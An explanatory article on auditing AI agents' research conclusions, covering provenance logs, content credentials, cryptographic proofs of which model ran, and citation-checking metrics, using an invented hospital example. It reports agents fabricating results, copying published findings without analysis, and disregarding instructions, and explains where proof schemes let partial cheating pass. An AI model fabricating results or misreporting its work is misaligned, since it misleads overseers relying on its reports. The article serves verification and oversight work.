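# Auditing how AI systems reach their conclusions: provenance, assumptions, uncertainty and the missing certification

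## What there is to check in a machine-generated conclusion

Auditing an AI system's conclusion means examining how the system arrived at it, much as an accountant examines how a company arrived at its reported profit. A conclusion here is a statement that the system offers for someone to believe or act on, such as that a drug is safe or that a policy worked. Most conclusions rest on many smaller claims, which a reader could check one at a time, and on a derivation, meaning the steps that lead from data and sources to the final statement. AI systems can now write a scientific report in minutes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) observes that, for a careful reader, tracing which passage supports which sentence now takes more effort than reading the report.

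In an invented example, a hospital's managers ask an AI agent whether the hospital's programme for patients going home lowered readmissions. The agent reads 14 papers, analyses the hospital's own records, and reports with "90% confidence" that the programme cut readmissions within 30 days by 12% (risk ratio 0.88). The risk ratio is the readmission rate for patients in the programme divided by the rate for comparable patients outside it. If 20 of every 100 patients outside the programme came back within 30 days, a ratio of 0.88 means that 17.6 of every 100 inside it did. The report reads well, and the managers have to decide whether to fund the programme for another year.

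### How an agent produces such a report

The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a study of a single task on a single dataset, found that two AI agents could reach different conclusions from the same data. Generating text this way often produces correct arithmetic and good arguments, but it can also produce a plausible number with no calculation behind it.

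Retrieval adds a search step, in which software looks up documents and places passages from them in the text that the model continues. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) describes a clinical version in which a doctor submits a question and gets back summaries of relevant publications and guidelines. The search typically ranks documents by closeness of topic. As Rasheed and colleagues point out, a query such as "treatment X reduces symptom Y" therefore brings up papers that mention both, including papers that refute the claim.

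With tool use, the model can write code that a surrounding program runs, and the result goes back into the text. The hospital's 0.88 may therefore come from a statistics package rather than from word prediction.

An agent is a system that does all this in a loop, with little or no human supervision. It plans, acts, takes in the result and picks the next step until it writes up its results. In *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task similar to the hospital's, with a study protocol, a database covering 299,712 patients and a limit of 100 steps. Each agent had to select the right patients, write the analysis code and submit its answers. A mistake in selecting the patients affects every later step.

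### Five questions about one answer

The managers could ask five things about the report.

1. What ran, on which data, and which model ran it?
2. Do the papers support the claims that cite them?
3. Are the steps valid?
4. What did the analysis assume?
5. How uncertain is the result?

Real runs suggest that the answers don't always go together, and that a report with an immaculate log can still have unsound code. The nearest counterpart to the hospital case is *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), which used data from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on 7,802 eyes with macular degeneration. The researchers ran an agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) 27 times and compared its analyses with a published one. In nine runs, they gave the agent a detailed plan that told it to leave the number of injections out of the regression formula and explained why. The runs that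 finished included it anyway. Yet the written results matched the execution logs in nearly all runs, so an auditor who checked only what ran and whether the report described it accurately would have passed them.

Good plans did not ensure good code either. When the agent had to draft its own plan, the two best plans led to the worst outputs, and six runs lost 184 eyes from the patient group, with no error message, because the code used a strict inequality where the definition needed "at least". These failures are real, but the proportions should not be given much weight because they come from one agent on one dataset.

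Steps can also go wrong outside the code. *ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for automating studies of patient records, locates failures at three transitions: from the question to the study specification, from the specification to the code, and from the result to the claim. In the hospital case, "readmission" might match a field that also counts planned returns for chemotherapy. The code might then count 30 days from admission instead of discharge. Even if both are right, the final claim could be that the programme "cut" readmissions when the analysis showed only a correlation.

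Checking all of this would still leave the 14 papers unchecked. Suppose the agent writes that discharge programmes lower readmissions and cites the READI trial, which tested a formal assessment of whether patients were ready to leave. The trial is real, randomised and on topic. But *Effect of Implementing Discharge Readiness Assessment in Adult Medical-Surgical Units* reports that, on hospital units whose readmissions were already low, 30-day readmissions rose by 2.60 percentage points under one version of the protocol and by 1.41 under another, with no effect under the remaining version. The trial therefore does not support the general claim, in the sense of giving good reason to believe it. Even if all 14 citations were perfect, they would not be evidence for the 0.88, which comes from the hospital's records.

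Valid steps can also rest on an untested assumption. The Moorfields analyses used Cox regression, which estimates how strongly a factor speeds up or slows down an event. Its standard form assumes that this effect stays constant over time. When the researchers later tested the published reference analysis, several key variables violated that assumption. None of the 27 original runs tested for this, and even a run that reproduced the reference exactly would have had the same problem.

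Sometimes the choice of analysis changes the answer. The Camden Coalition in New Jersey runs a care programme for patients with repeated hospital stays. Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) tested it in a randomised trial of 800 patients and found no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days, according to the review *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) took account of how far patients participated in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, a reanalysis partly from the Coalition itself. Greater participation went with significantly lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days. They say this effect is missed by an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to the programme with everyone assigned to usual care, whether or not they took part. The two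 results do not strictly contradict each other, since they concern different quantities and partly different periods. But the reanalysis needs a way to pick out control patients who resemble the ones who took part, which randomisation alone does not supply. A manager who reads either result should know which analysis produced it.

The "90% confidence" could be the confidence level of a statistical interval around 0.88, the probability that the programme worked at all, or a figure that the language model wrote because reports of this kind contain such figures. Even a properly computed interval typically allows for chance variation in the data but not for uncertainty about the analyst's choices.

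Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, measured how much those choices can matter. They gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading records for one stock-market fund and had each agent test six hypotheses. The median estimate of growth in trading volume was 5.84% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points. A single choice between defensible options, whether to measure volume in dollars or in shares, explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread shrank to a quarter of a percentage point or less. Economists call this variation between analysts "nonstandard errors", and an interval computed within any single analysis does not include it.

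A neat statement of uncertainty also doesn't show that an analysis took place. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some agents returned confident reports whose results were entirely made up. Others reproduced the published findings from their training data without analysing the dataset they were given, and their reports might even contain the right numbers.

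### Truth, origin and certification

A true conclusion can come from a faulty derivation. In the published Moorfields analysis, each five-letter advantage in starting vision on the eye chart was associated with a 43% higher rate of reaching good vision (a hazard ratio of 1.434). One of the runs with a supplied plan almost matched this, at 1.436, even though its formula included the forbidden injection count. Another run with the same model, prompt and mode of use also included the count and produced 1.264. An auditor who saw only the first result would have had no warning that the same mistake could lead to the second.

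*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found the same pattern on question-answering and mathematics tasks. Across 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models, 50% to 69% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. Those percentages depend on the threshold the researchers chose for their own score, and the models are old and small, so they are a poor guide to the rate in current systems. Conversely, a sound derivation can reach a false conclusion if an assumption is false or the data are unrepresentative.

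Reading the explanation closely may not reveal which case applies. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics questions, some with an irrelevant passage added. With the passage, correct answers fell from 62% to 49%, but the explanations remained coherent and the answers consistent across repeated attempts. So if the hospital's agent answered the same question five times and gave 0.88 each time, that would be weak evidence that 0.88 is right.

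A provenance record lists which data, software, models and people produced an output, and in what order, but it cannot replace evidence for a claim. If the hospital had a perfect record, with a digital signature on every file, it would show that the results table came from a particular script and a particular extract of the records. But if the extract left out patients who were readmitted to a different hospital, the calculation would be flawed even though the record was complete. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly write in *AI Identity* that a credential for running software "authenticates the container and not the content". Rasheed and colleagues argue on similar grounds for claim-level auditability, where each key claim links to the specific evidence behind it. Origin still matters, because evidence from a table that no script produced is worthless.

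A certificate is a statement by an independent body that something, often a whole system, meets a published requirement, based on a defined test. If the system behaves the same way every time, the certificate also covers a good deal about its outputs. US aviation rules require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. Agents built on language models do not behave that way, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential for what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. The Moorfields runs that gave 1.436 and 1.264 came from the same system, so any certificate for that system would have covered both.

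ProCARE shows one way to check a single output. For each factual claim in a report, the system generates an "evidence certificate" that links the claim to a result file, the code that produced it, the relevant part of the study specification, an entry in the description of the data and, where needed, a stated assumption. The system removes claims it cannot trace or rewrites them as limitations, and it does not let a purely descriptive analysis support a causal claim. These checks are much closer to what the hospital's managers need than a general approval of the agent would be. However, the system issues the certificates for its own report, so they are not certification in the sense above. Fan and colleagues do not treat certificate coverage alone as evidence of clinical, causal or statistical correctness.

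### Why a benchmark score does not answer the questions

The agent's vendor might reply that the agent scores 95% on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. If the hospital's question resembles those tasks, the score is a rough starting estimate of how often such answers are right. But the managers can't tell from the score whether this particular answer is right, and the papers, code and assumptions behind the answer remain unexamined.

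An average also hides how an agent behaves from one run to the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure of outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed on a task. Suppose two agents both score 60%. The first always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the others, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds in 60% of runs on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. A user can learn which kinds of task to avoid with the first agent, but not with the second, because it is equally likely to fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which they measure through consistency, robustness to altered conditions and the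 predictability of failures.

The definition of a correct answer also matters. On the 162 hospital-record studies that Li and colleagues assembled, the best agent chose the right qualitative finding 71% of the time but got every required part of a study right in only 39.9% of cases. The agent used a 2025 model, and current models would probably do better, but the scoring rule would still be loose for the managers' purposes. An estimated effect counts as a match if it has the same direction as the published effect and agrees with it on statistical significance. A risk ratio of 0.88 therefore counts as a match for a published 0.60 if both confidence intervals exclude 1, even though the first means that a programme prevents 12% of readmissions and the second 40%. Li and colleagues also note that different analytical operations can give similar results but have different causal meanings.

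The score also depends on the agent framework the model runs in. In the same tests, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 31% of the studies in one framework and about 1% in another, where it often stopped after its first answer with a question about whether to continue. A published figure for the model would therefore be of little use to the hospital unless its own agent ran in the same framework.

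## Recording what was run, and proving which model ran

The managers can answer most of their first question, about what ran, from records that software keeps while the agent works. These records take few resources to keep and an auditor can read them, but a dishonest or careless record-keeper can make them worthless. For the narrower question of which model ran, cryptographers have built proofs that a user can check without trusting the model's provider.

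### Entities, activities and agents

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general model for provenance records. It has three basic categories. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table or a report. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. The hospital's AI agent is an agent in this sense, and so are the analysts who started it.

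Named relations connect the three. Part of the hospital's record might look like this:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis run | used | Extract of patient records |
| Analysis run | used | Analysis script |
| Results table | wasGeneratedBy | Analysis run |
| Analysis run | wasAssociatedWith | AI agent |
| AI agent | actedOnBehalfOf | Hospital's analysts |
| Report | wasDerivedFrom | Results table |
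| Report | wasAttributedTo | AI agent |

The relations point backwards in time, so an auditor who doubts the risk ratio of 0.88 can trace it from the report to the results table, then to the run that generated the table, and then to the extract and the script. If someone corrects the extract on Tuesday, the corrected version is a new entity, so the record still links Monday's table to Monday's data. W3C also published rules that software can use to find impossible histories. For example, no activity may use an entity before that entity exists, so a results table older than its own data would fail the check.

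PROV's relation *used* does not establish that a result depended on an input. If the analysis run loaded a file of patients' postcodes and then ignored it, PROV would correctly list the file as used, although changing it would not have changed the result. W3C's specification warns that an activity can use one entity and generate another without the second deriving from the first. To establish dependence in the sense meant here, someone has to change the input and run the analysis again.

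### Logs, and how to make them hard to alter

PROV supplies a vocabulary, but a program still has to write the entries. For an AI agent, the natural choice is the program that passes text to the model and runs its code. It can log every model call and tool call, with the time, the input, the output and any error message. An auditor could then search the log for the step at which a statistics package returned 0.88. If no such step exists, the agent made the number up, as some agents did in the pilot runs of Bertran and colleagues.

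A log of this kind records only what passes through the program. It does not record the calculations inside the model that led it to choose one regression over another, and it does not cover other sessions. An analyst could run the agent five times and hand over only the log from the run with the most pleasing result, and that log would be complete and accurate for that run.

Someone could also edit the log afterwards. Hash chaining makes edits detectable. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

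h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

If someone alters entry 40, h(40) and every later value change. However, the owner of the log can alter entry 40 and recompute the rest of the chain. The method therefore protects outsiders only if the owner regularly gives the latest fingerprint to someone else, such as a timestamping service or the hospital. Even then, it protects entries only once they are in the chain, so it does not detect entries that were already false or events that the program never logged.

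A related structure, the Merkle tree, hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint, called the root, remains. With a million entries, about 20 fingerprints are enough to show that a particular entry belongs under the root. The proof systems described below use the same structure so that any change to the billions of numbers in a model can be detected.

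### Content credentials and the EU's marking duty

Logs usually stay with whoever ran the agent, while the report is passed on to others. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains a standard for attaching provenance to a file. The attached record, called a content credential, lists facts such as the software that made the file, whether generative AI was involved and which earlier files went into it. It also contains a hash of the content, and the producer signs the credential with a digital key. Anyone can check that the signature is valid and that the content still matches the hash.

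If the hospital received its report as a PDF with such a credential, the managers could confirm that it came from the vendor's software and that nobody had since changed 0.88 to 0.78. The credential would not show that 0.88 was right. A missing credential is also poor evidence that a person wrote the text, because the credential is lost when someone takes a screenshot or copies the text into another document.

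Article 50 of the EU AI Act makes one part of this compulsory. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Exceptions include systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although an amendment gives generators already on the market by then a few more months. The marking duty is separate from the Act's logging duties for high-risk systems.

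A provider can mark text with metadata or with a watermark in the wording. One common watermark design slightly favours certain words according to a secret rule, and a detector checks whether they appear more often than chance would explain. Short texts contain too few words for a reliable count, and rewording weakens the signal. More importantly for an auditor, Article 50 concerns only whether AI made the content. A compliant mark on the hospital's report need not identify the model, the data or the 14 papers, or link each claim to its source.

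### The statement to be proved

A log entry that names a model is only the provider's claim about which model ran. A provider can save money in several ways without the customer noticing, because the reply can still be fluent. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking commercial AI services, lists smaller models at busy times, coarser number formats, skipped layers, shortened context, reduced reasoning budgets and cached answers to similar requests.

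An auditor needs to know which version of a model is running because test results apply only to the version tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants gave considerable attention to proving which version is running. With such a proof, an auditor could establish whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives the statement to be proved as an equation:

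y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the output, x is the prompt, and W is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The seed r is the number that determines all the random choices, and F is the exact procedure that turns these inputs into text. In advance, the provider publishes a commitment to W, which is a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights and, in some designs, reveals nothing about them.

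The server must not choose the seed r. Otherwise it could generate a thousand replies from different seeds, send the one its operator preferred, and still correctly prove that the committed model produced it.

An agent's report involves many such equations. A run of 100 steps might call the model 100 times, and the prompt for each call typically contains much of what happened before, including tool results. The statistics package runs outside F, so proofs of these equations would show that the committed model wrote a given script and later wrote the sentence about 0.88, but they would not cover the script's execution.

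### Whom the user has to trust

In a signed receipt, the provider states that a named model produced output y from input x. The signature prevents outsiders from forging the statement and the provider from denying it later, which is useful in a dispute. But the user still has to trust the provider, because a receipt is, as Song puts it, "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

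Trusted hardware moves the trust to the chip maker. A special area of the processor isolates the computation, measures the software loaded into it, and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user compares the measurement with a published value. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents such tools as a way to secure its model weights and its users' data. The performance loss is small. On an H100, a widely used data-centre graphics processor (GPU), Song cites a throughput loss of 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one. The user must rely on the manufacturer's root keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as timing. Song also notes that the approach ties the service to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's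 Trainium chips.

Another option is to repeat the computation. The hospital could do this itself if its agent used an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. If several outside parties do the work instead, the user typically has to trust that at least one of them is honest.

Rounding can also make a repeated run produce a different reply. Language models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions matters. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot hold the final digit, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on its software and on how many requests it is handling at once. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the replies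 diverge from then on. Verde, a scheme for resolving disputes between parties who repeat a computation, enforces a fixed order of additions, but according to Song, this slows a single GPU by 58% to 98% in the 32-bit format.

Statistical fingerprints tolerate these differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes one. The provider stores a compressed summary of the largest values in the model's final internal layer. A checker then runs the same model on the text and tests whether its values are close enough to the stored ones. The summary takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a reply of 1,000 tokens. In the developers' tests on several types of GPU, the method detected changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision without error. Checking was much faster than generating the text, because a model can process existing text in parallel.

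DiFR (abstract on the site of the research programme MATS) can work from the output tokens alone. It distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that a test scores a random altered case as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A variant that uses the model's internal values needed two tokens. These results are impressive for checks that take so little computation, but they come from particular kinds of substitution, and a provider who designs a cheat around the test would be harder to catch. The checker also needs the weights and the full prompt. A customer of a closed commercial model does not have these and would have to trust an auditor to whom the provider gives access.

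Only cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a particular party. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else, so a provider can prove that the output y came from the committed weights while keeping the weights secret. The user must still trust the mathematical assumptions behind the cryptography and, in practice, the software that implements it.

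### How a proof can be quicker to check than the computation

It may seem odd that anyone could check a computation with hundreds of billions of steps without repeating it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows why this is possible. Suppose a prover claims that two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, multiply to give C. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random vector v and test whether

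A(Bv) = Cv

This takes three million. If the arithmetic is done in a finite field (a number system with p elements that wraps around, like a clock), a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. That probability is already small when p is about two billion, and practical systems make it far smaller by drawing their random values from larger fields.

Proof systems extend this idea so that the checker never needs the matrices. The prover runs the model, records the intermediate values and commits to all of them. The rules of the model become equations between these values. For steps that are awkward to express as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed public table. Random challenges then test all the equations at once. The prover computes the challenges by hashing its own commitments, so it cannot know them before fixing its values.

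The method needs exact arithmetic, so most such systems replace the floating-point model with a version that uses only integers. It also takes a lot of computation. Solberg estimates that the record for one sequence of 16,384 tokens, on a model with 32 billion parameters, contains about 600 billion committed values. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say that earlier proof systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and propose a lighter protocol that checks samples of the computation instead.

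### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source research prototype, on 2 November. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and they tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only about 17 billion of them. The version they proved is an integer model made from a third party's 4-bit compression of the weights.

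The provider first commits to the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), this takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A user downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once, then one proof per request. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 MB. Checking it doesn't require a GPU and takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds with one.

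Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. One H100 proves about 110 tokens per second, using 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, needs to process the same text as a prompt. Earlier systems were much slower. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figure, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, or about 51 seconds per token. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

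The speed is an advance, but the benchmark covers less than a typical user would assume. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the model's top choice after the text in the window. Another option checks every token of a stored reply, and Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports no measurable loss of speed from this. However, that option accepts tokens other than the top choice, so it gives weaker assurance about each token. Solberg says that FlashProve does not check random sampling and that a reply the provider cut short still passes. The window of 1,024 tokens, a few pages at most, is also too small for the hospital's agent, which had to read 14 papers.

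The most awkward problem is that providers don't normally run the integer model. Anthropic's researchers took 192 replies generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and compared them with the integer model's top choices. Ticong reports that none matched at every position. This isn't surprising, because the integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. If disagreements at the lower rate were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match at every position (0.932^100 ≈ 0.0009). An honest provider that served the floating-point model would therefore fail the strict check almost every time, and a failure would not be evidence of substitution. To use the strict check, the provider has to serve the integer model.

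The software also needs checking. The team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false statements except with negligible probability, and keeps the weights secret. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean. The fast verifier, written in C++, has no such guarantee, though the two verifiers agreed on every test. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. Infobae also reports that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights, and that the prototype has no defence against this.

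### Two answers to the mismatch

Solberg and Song both published alternatives soon afterwards. Solberg's system, Sable, requires the provider to run the integer model, while Song's FlashProve-Next lets the provider keep its floating-point system and accepts results within rounding error.

Sable's guarantee is more complete because its proof covers every token of the reply, the rule for stopping, and any random choices, which follow from a seed that the server did not pick. On one GPU, Sable proved the computation of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds and on 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own integer engine. Solberg estimates that the shorter proof cost 6.4 cents.

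Exactness reduces the model's quality. Sable's integer version picks the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) is 8.3% higher. On two benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, the integer versions of two other Qwen models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, so the practical damage may be modest. Under a load of 32 simultaneous requests, serving runs at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version.

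Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little information about the weights, and by Solberg's estimate about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them. This rules out using Sable for closed models but is harmless for open ones. Open weights also make the commitment easier to trust, because anyone can download the model and recompute the Merkle root. The proofs are 106 to 477 MiB, so Solberg sees auditors as the natural users.

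Song objects to integer models because of the mismatch itself and because of a risk to secrecy. If rounding sometimes prevents an honest provider from producing a proof, each failure reveals something about the hidden computation. In FlashProve-Next, the provider runs its usual software and stores intermediate values. The prover then selects random pieces of the computation and random tokens, and proves that each selected piece is correct within a stated rounding tolerance. The weights, hidden system prompt and hidden reasoning stay secret.

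The strength of this guarantee depends on how much of the computation is bad and on how many pieces the prover samples. If a share σ of the computation is bad and the prover samples k pieces, the chance that every sampled piece is good is

(1 − σ)^k

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this is 2^−105. A dishonest provider can retry with new random values, so the design allows for 2^64 attempts, which leaves a chance of about 2^−41. But this protection applies only from the threshold up. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and always pass. Song argues that realistic cheats are cruder, since routing a request to a cheaper model makes every piece of it bad. This is plausible for a provider that wants to save money, but less reassuring for the hospital, where replacing one token could turn 0.88 into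 0.78. Song acknowledges that the system may miss small changes to the output.

Tightening the threshold σ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and increases the computation needed for proving by a factor of about 6.6.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion |
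| Arithmetic | Integer | Integer | Floating-point, as served |
| Coverage of a proof | One top-choice token by default | Whole reply | Random samples of the computation and tokens |
| Proving cost relative to ordinary use | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times | About 103 times |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Weights stay secret | Yes | No | Yes |

The overhead figures come from each project's own tests and use different baselines, so they give only a rough ranking. FlashProve measures its overhead against prompt processing on eight GPUs, Sable against its own integer engine, and FlashProve-Next against a single stream of requests. Solberg's comparison per active parameter and token is fairer. It shows FlashProve taking about as long as Sable does on ordinary models, and 6 to 11 times less time than Sable does on a mixture of experts.

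Even with sampling, FlashProve-Next still takes a lot of computation. Its figure in the table is for a model about 50 times smaller than Sable's, in a mode that needs an outside source of randomness. Song therefore suggests proving at most 1% of replies, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them. That could deter a provider from cheating on a large scale, but the hospital's report would most likely have no proof. Song also tested a 30-billion-parameter model, but the test covered only one component of the computation and did not tie the result to the reply the user received.

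### What a valid proof leaves open

If these systems became practical for every model call, with no restriction on length and no mismatch, the hospital could be certain that the committed model had produced each piece of text in its agent's run. It would still have to check whether the text was correct. If the model had invented 0.88 without running any script, the proof would be valid, because the committed model did write 0.88. The proof would also be valid for the faulty code in the Moorfields runs.

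A proof also does not verify data from outside the model. It treats a tool's output as part of the prompt, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of such outputs from the guarantee. The proof would therefore not reveal that an extract of the patient records was incomplete. A signed log of the database query would help an auditor discover the missing records, but only if the auditor read the query.

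The commitment also fixes a set of weights without testing their quality, so a provider can commit to a poor model. Song cites an extreme case from Gong, Liu and Li (2026), who showed that a provider can fill a nominally large model with zeros or other trivial weights. The architecture appears to have hundreds of billions of parameters and every proof is valid, but most of the computation does nothing. An independent evaluator could guard against this by testing the model and publishing the commitment alongside the results. The managers could then confirm that the tested model wrote their report, but not that the report is right.

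## Tracing claims to the sources that support them

To find out whether the 14 papers cited in the hospital's report support it, someone has to compare each paper with the sentences that cite it. Proof that a particular model wrote the report doesn't answer this question. Software can now do most of the comparison. Its results suggest that research agents usually link to a real and relevant page, but that the page often doesn't support the sentence.

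### The checking pipeline

The checker first splits the report into claims, because one sentence can contain several. "A review of 12 trials found that discharge programmes cut readmissions by a fifth, mostly among older patients" makes separate claims about the number of trials, the size of the effect and the patients who benefited. A source might support the first two but contain nothing about age.

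*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break an answer into statements and set aside those with no relevant content, such as "That's a great question!" *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program that cuts the text into sentences. The program gives the same result every time but doesn't split compound sentences.

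The checker then matches each claim to its citations. Language models often put a single citation at the end of a passage, so Onweller and colleagues' program applies that citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. This is a sensible way to read such citations, but it can attribute a sentence to a source that the agent didn't use to write it.

Next, the checker fetches the sources. In DeepTRACE, this failed for roughly 15% of web addresses because the page had disappeared or was behind a paywall. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by taking the pages from the agent's own log, which preserves the text the agent saw even if the website has since changed.

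Finally, a judge, usually another language model, reads the claim with the source and decides whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. *CompareDR* (2026) uses a finer scale, with "partial" for a source that supports only one part of a claim and "insufficient material" for cases such as a page that would not load. Its judge also decides separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the available evidence as a whole does. If the hospital's agent cites the wrong paper for a true claim, finding a better paper later doesn't make the citation correct.

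Many audits reduce the verdict to yes or no. Onweller and colleagues' judge gives a 0 whether the source contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. The difference matters to the managers because a reference is missing if the source doesn't mention the claim, but the claim itself may be false if the source contradicts it, as the READI trial does when cited for a general benefit of discharge programmes.

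### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources cited for them. Suppose ten claims in a report need a source, the agent gives one source each for six of them, and five of those sources support their claims. Precision is then 5/6, or 0.83, and recall is 5/10, or 0.5. An agent can raise its precision by citing only when the match is obvious, but its recall will fall.

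These terms do not have a single meaning in the literature, so a vendor's "90% citation recall" is hard to interpret without a definition. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues build two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. Grid C has a 1 where the statement cites the source. Grid F has a 1 where the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. They then calculate

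citation accuracy = Σ(C × F) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × F) / ΣF

Accuracy is the same as precision. Thoroughness is stricter than recall when more than one source supports a claim. If three sources support a claim and the agent cites one of them, the claim is fully supported under recall, but under thoroughness the agent has made only one of three correct citations.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) instead uses precision and recall to measure how far the agent's list of papers overlaps with the papers that human researchers cited on the same question. An agent could score well on this measure even if none of its sentences were supported by the sources it cited.

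### The Auditable Autonomous Research measures

In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed a broader set of measures, the Auditable Autonomous Research standard. It assumes that the agent keeps a graph as it works, with nodes for sources (each with an excerpt and retrieval time), reasoning steps and claims. Arrows labelled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite" connect the nodes. A W3C PROV record can show that the report derived from a paper. This graph would also show which claim the paper supports, and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 1.

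Suppose the hospital's report makes five main claims with eight citations in total, and two pairs of the papers it cites disagree. The audit times in this example are also invented.

| Measure | Formula | Hospital's report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources / all claims | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose support score exceeds a threshold / all citations | 6/8 = 0.75 |
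| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses / all conflicts between its sources | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | (4 + 6 + 11)/3 = 7 |

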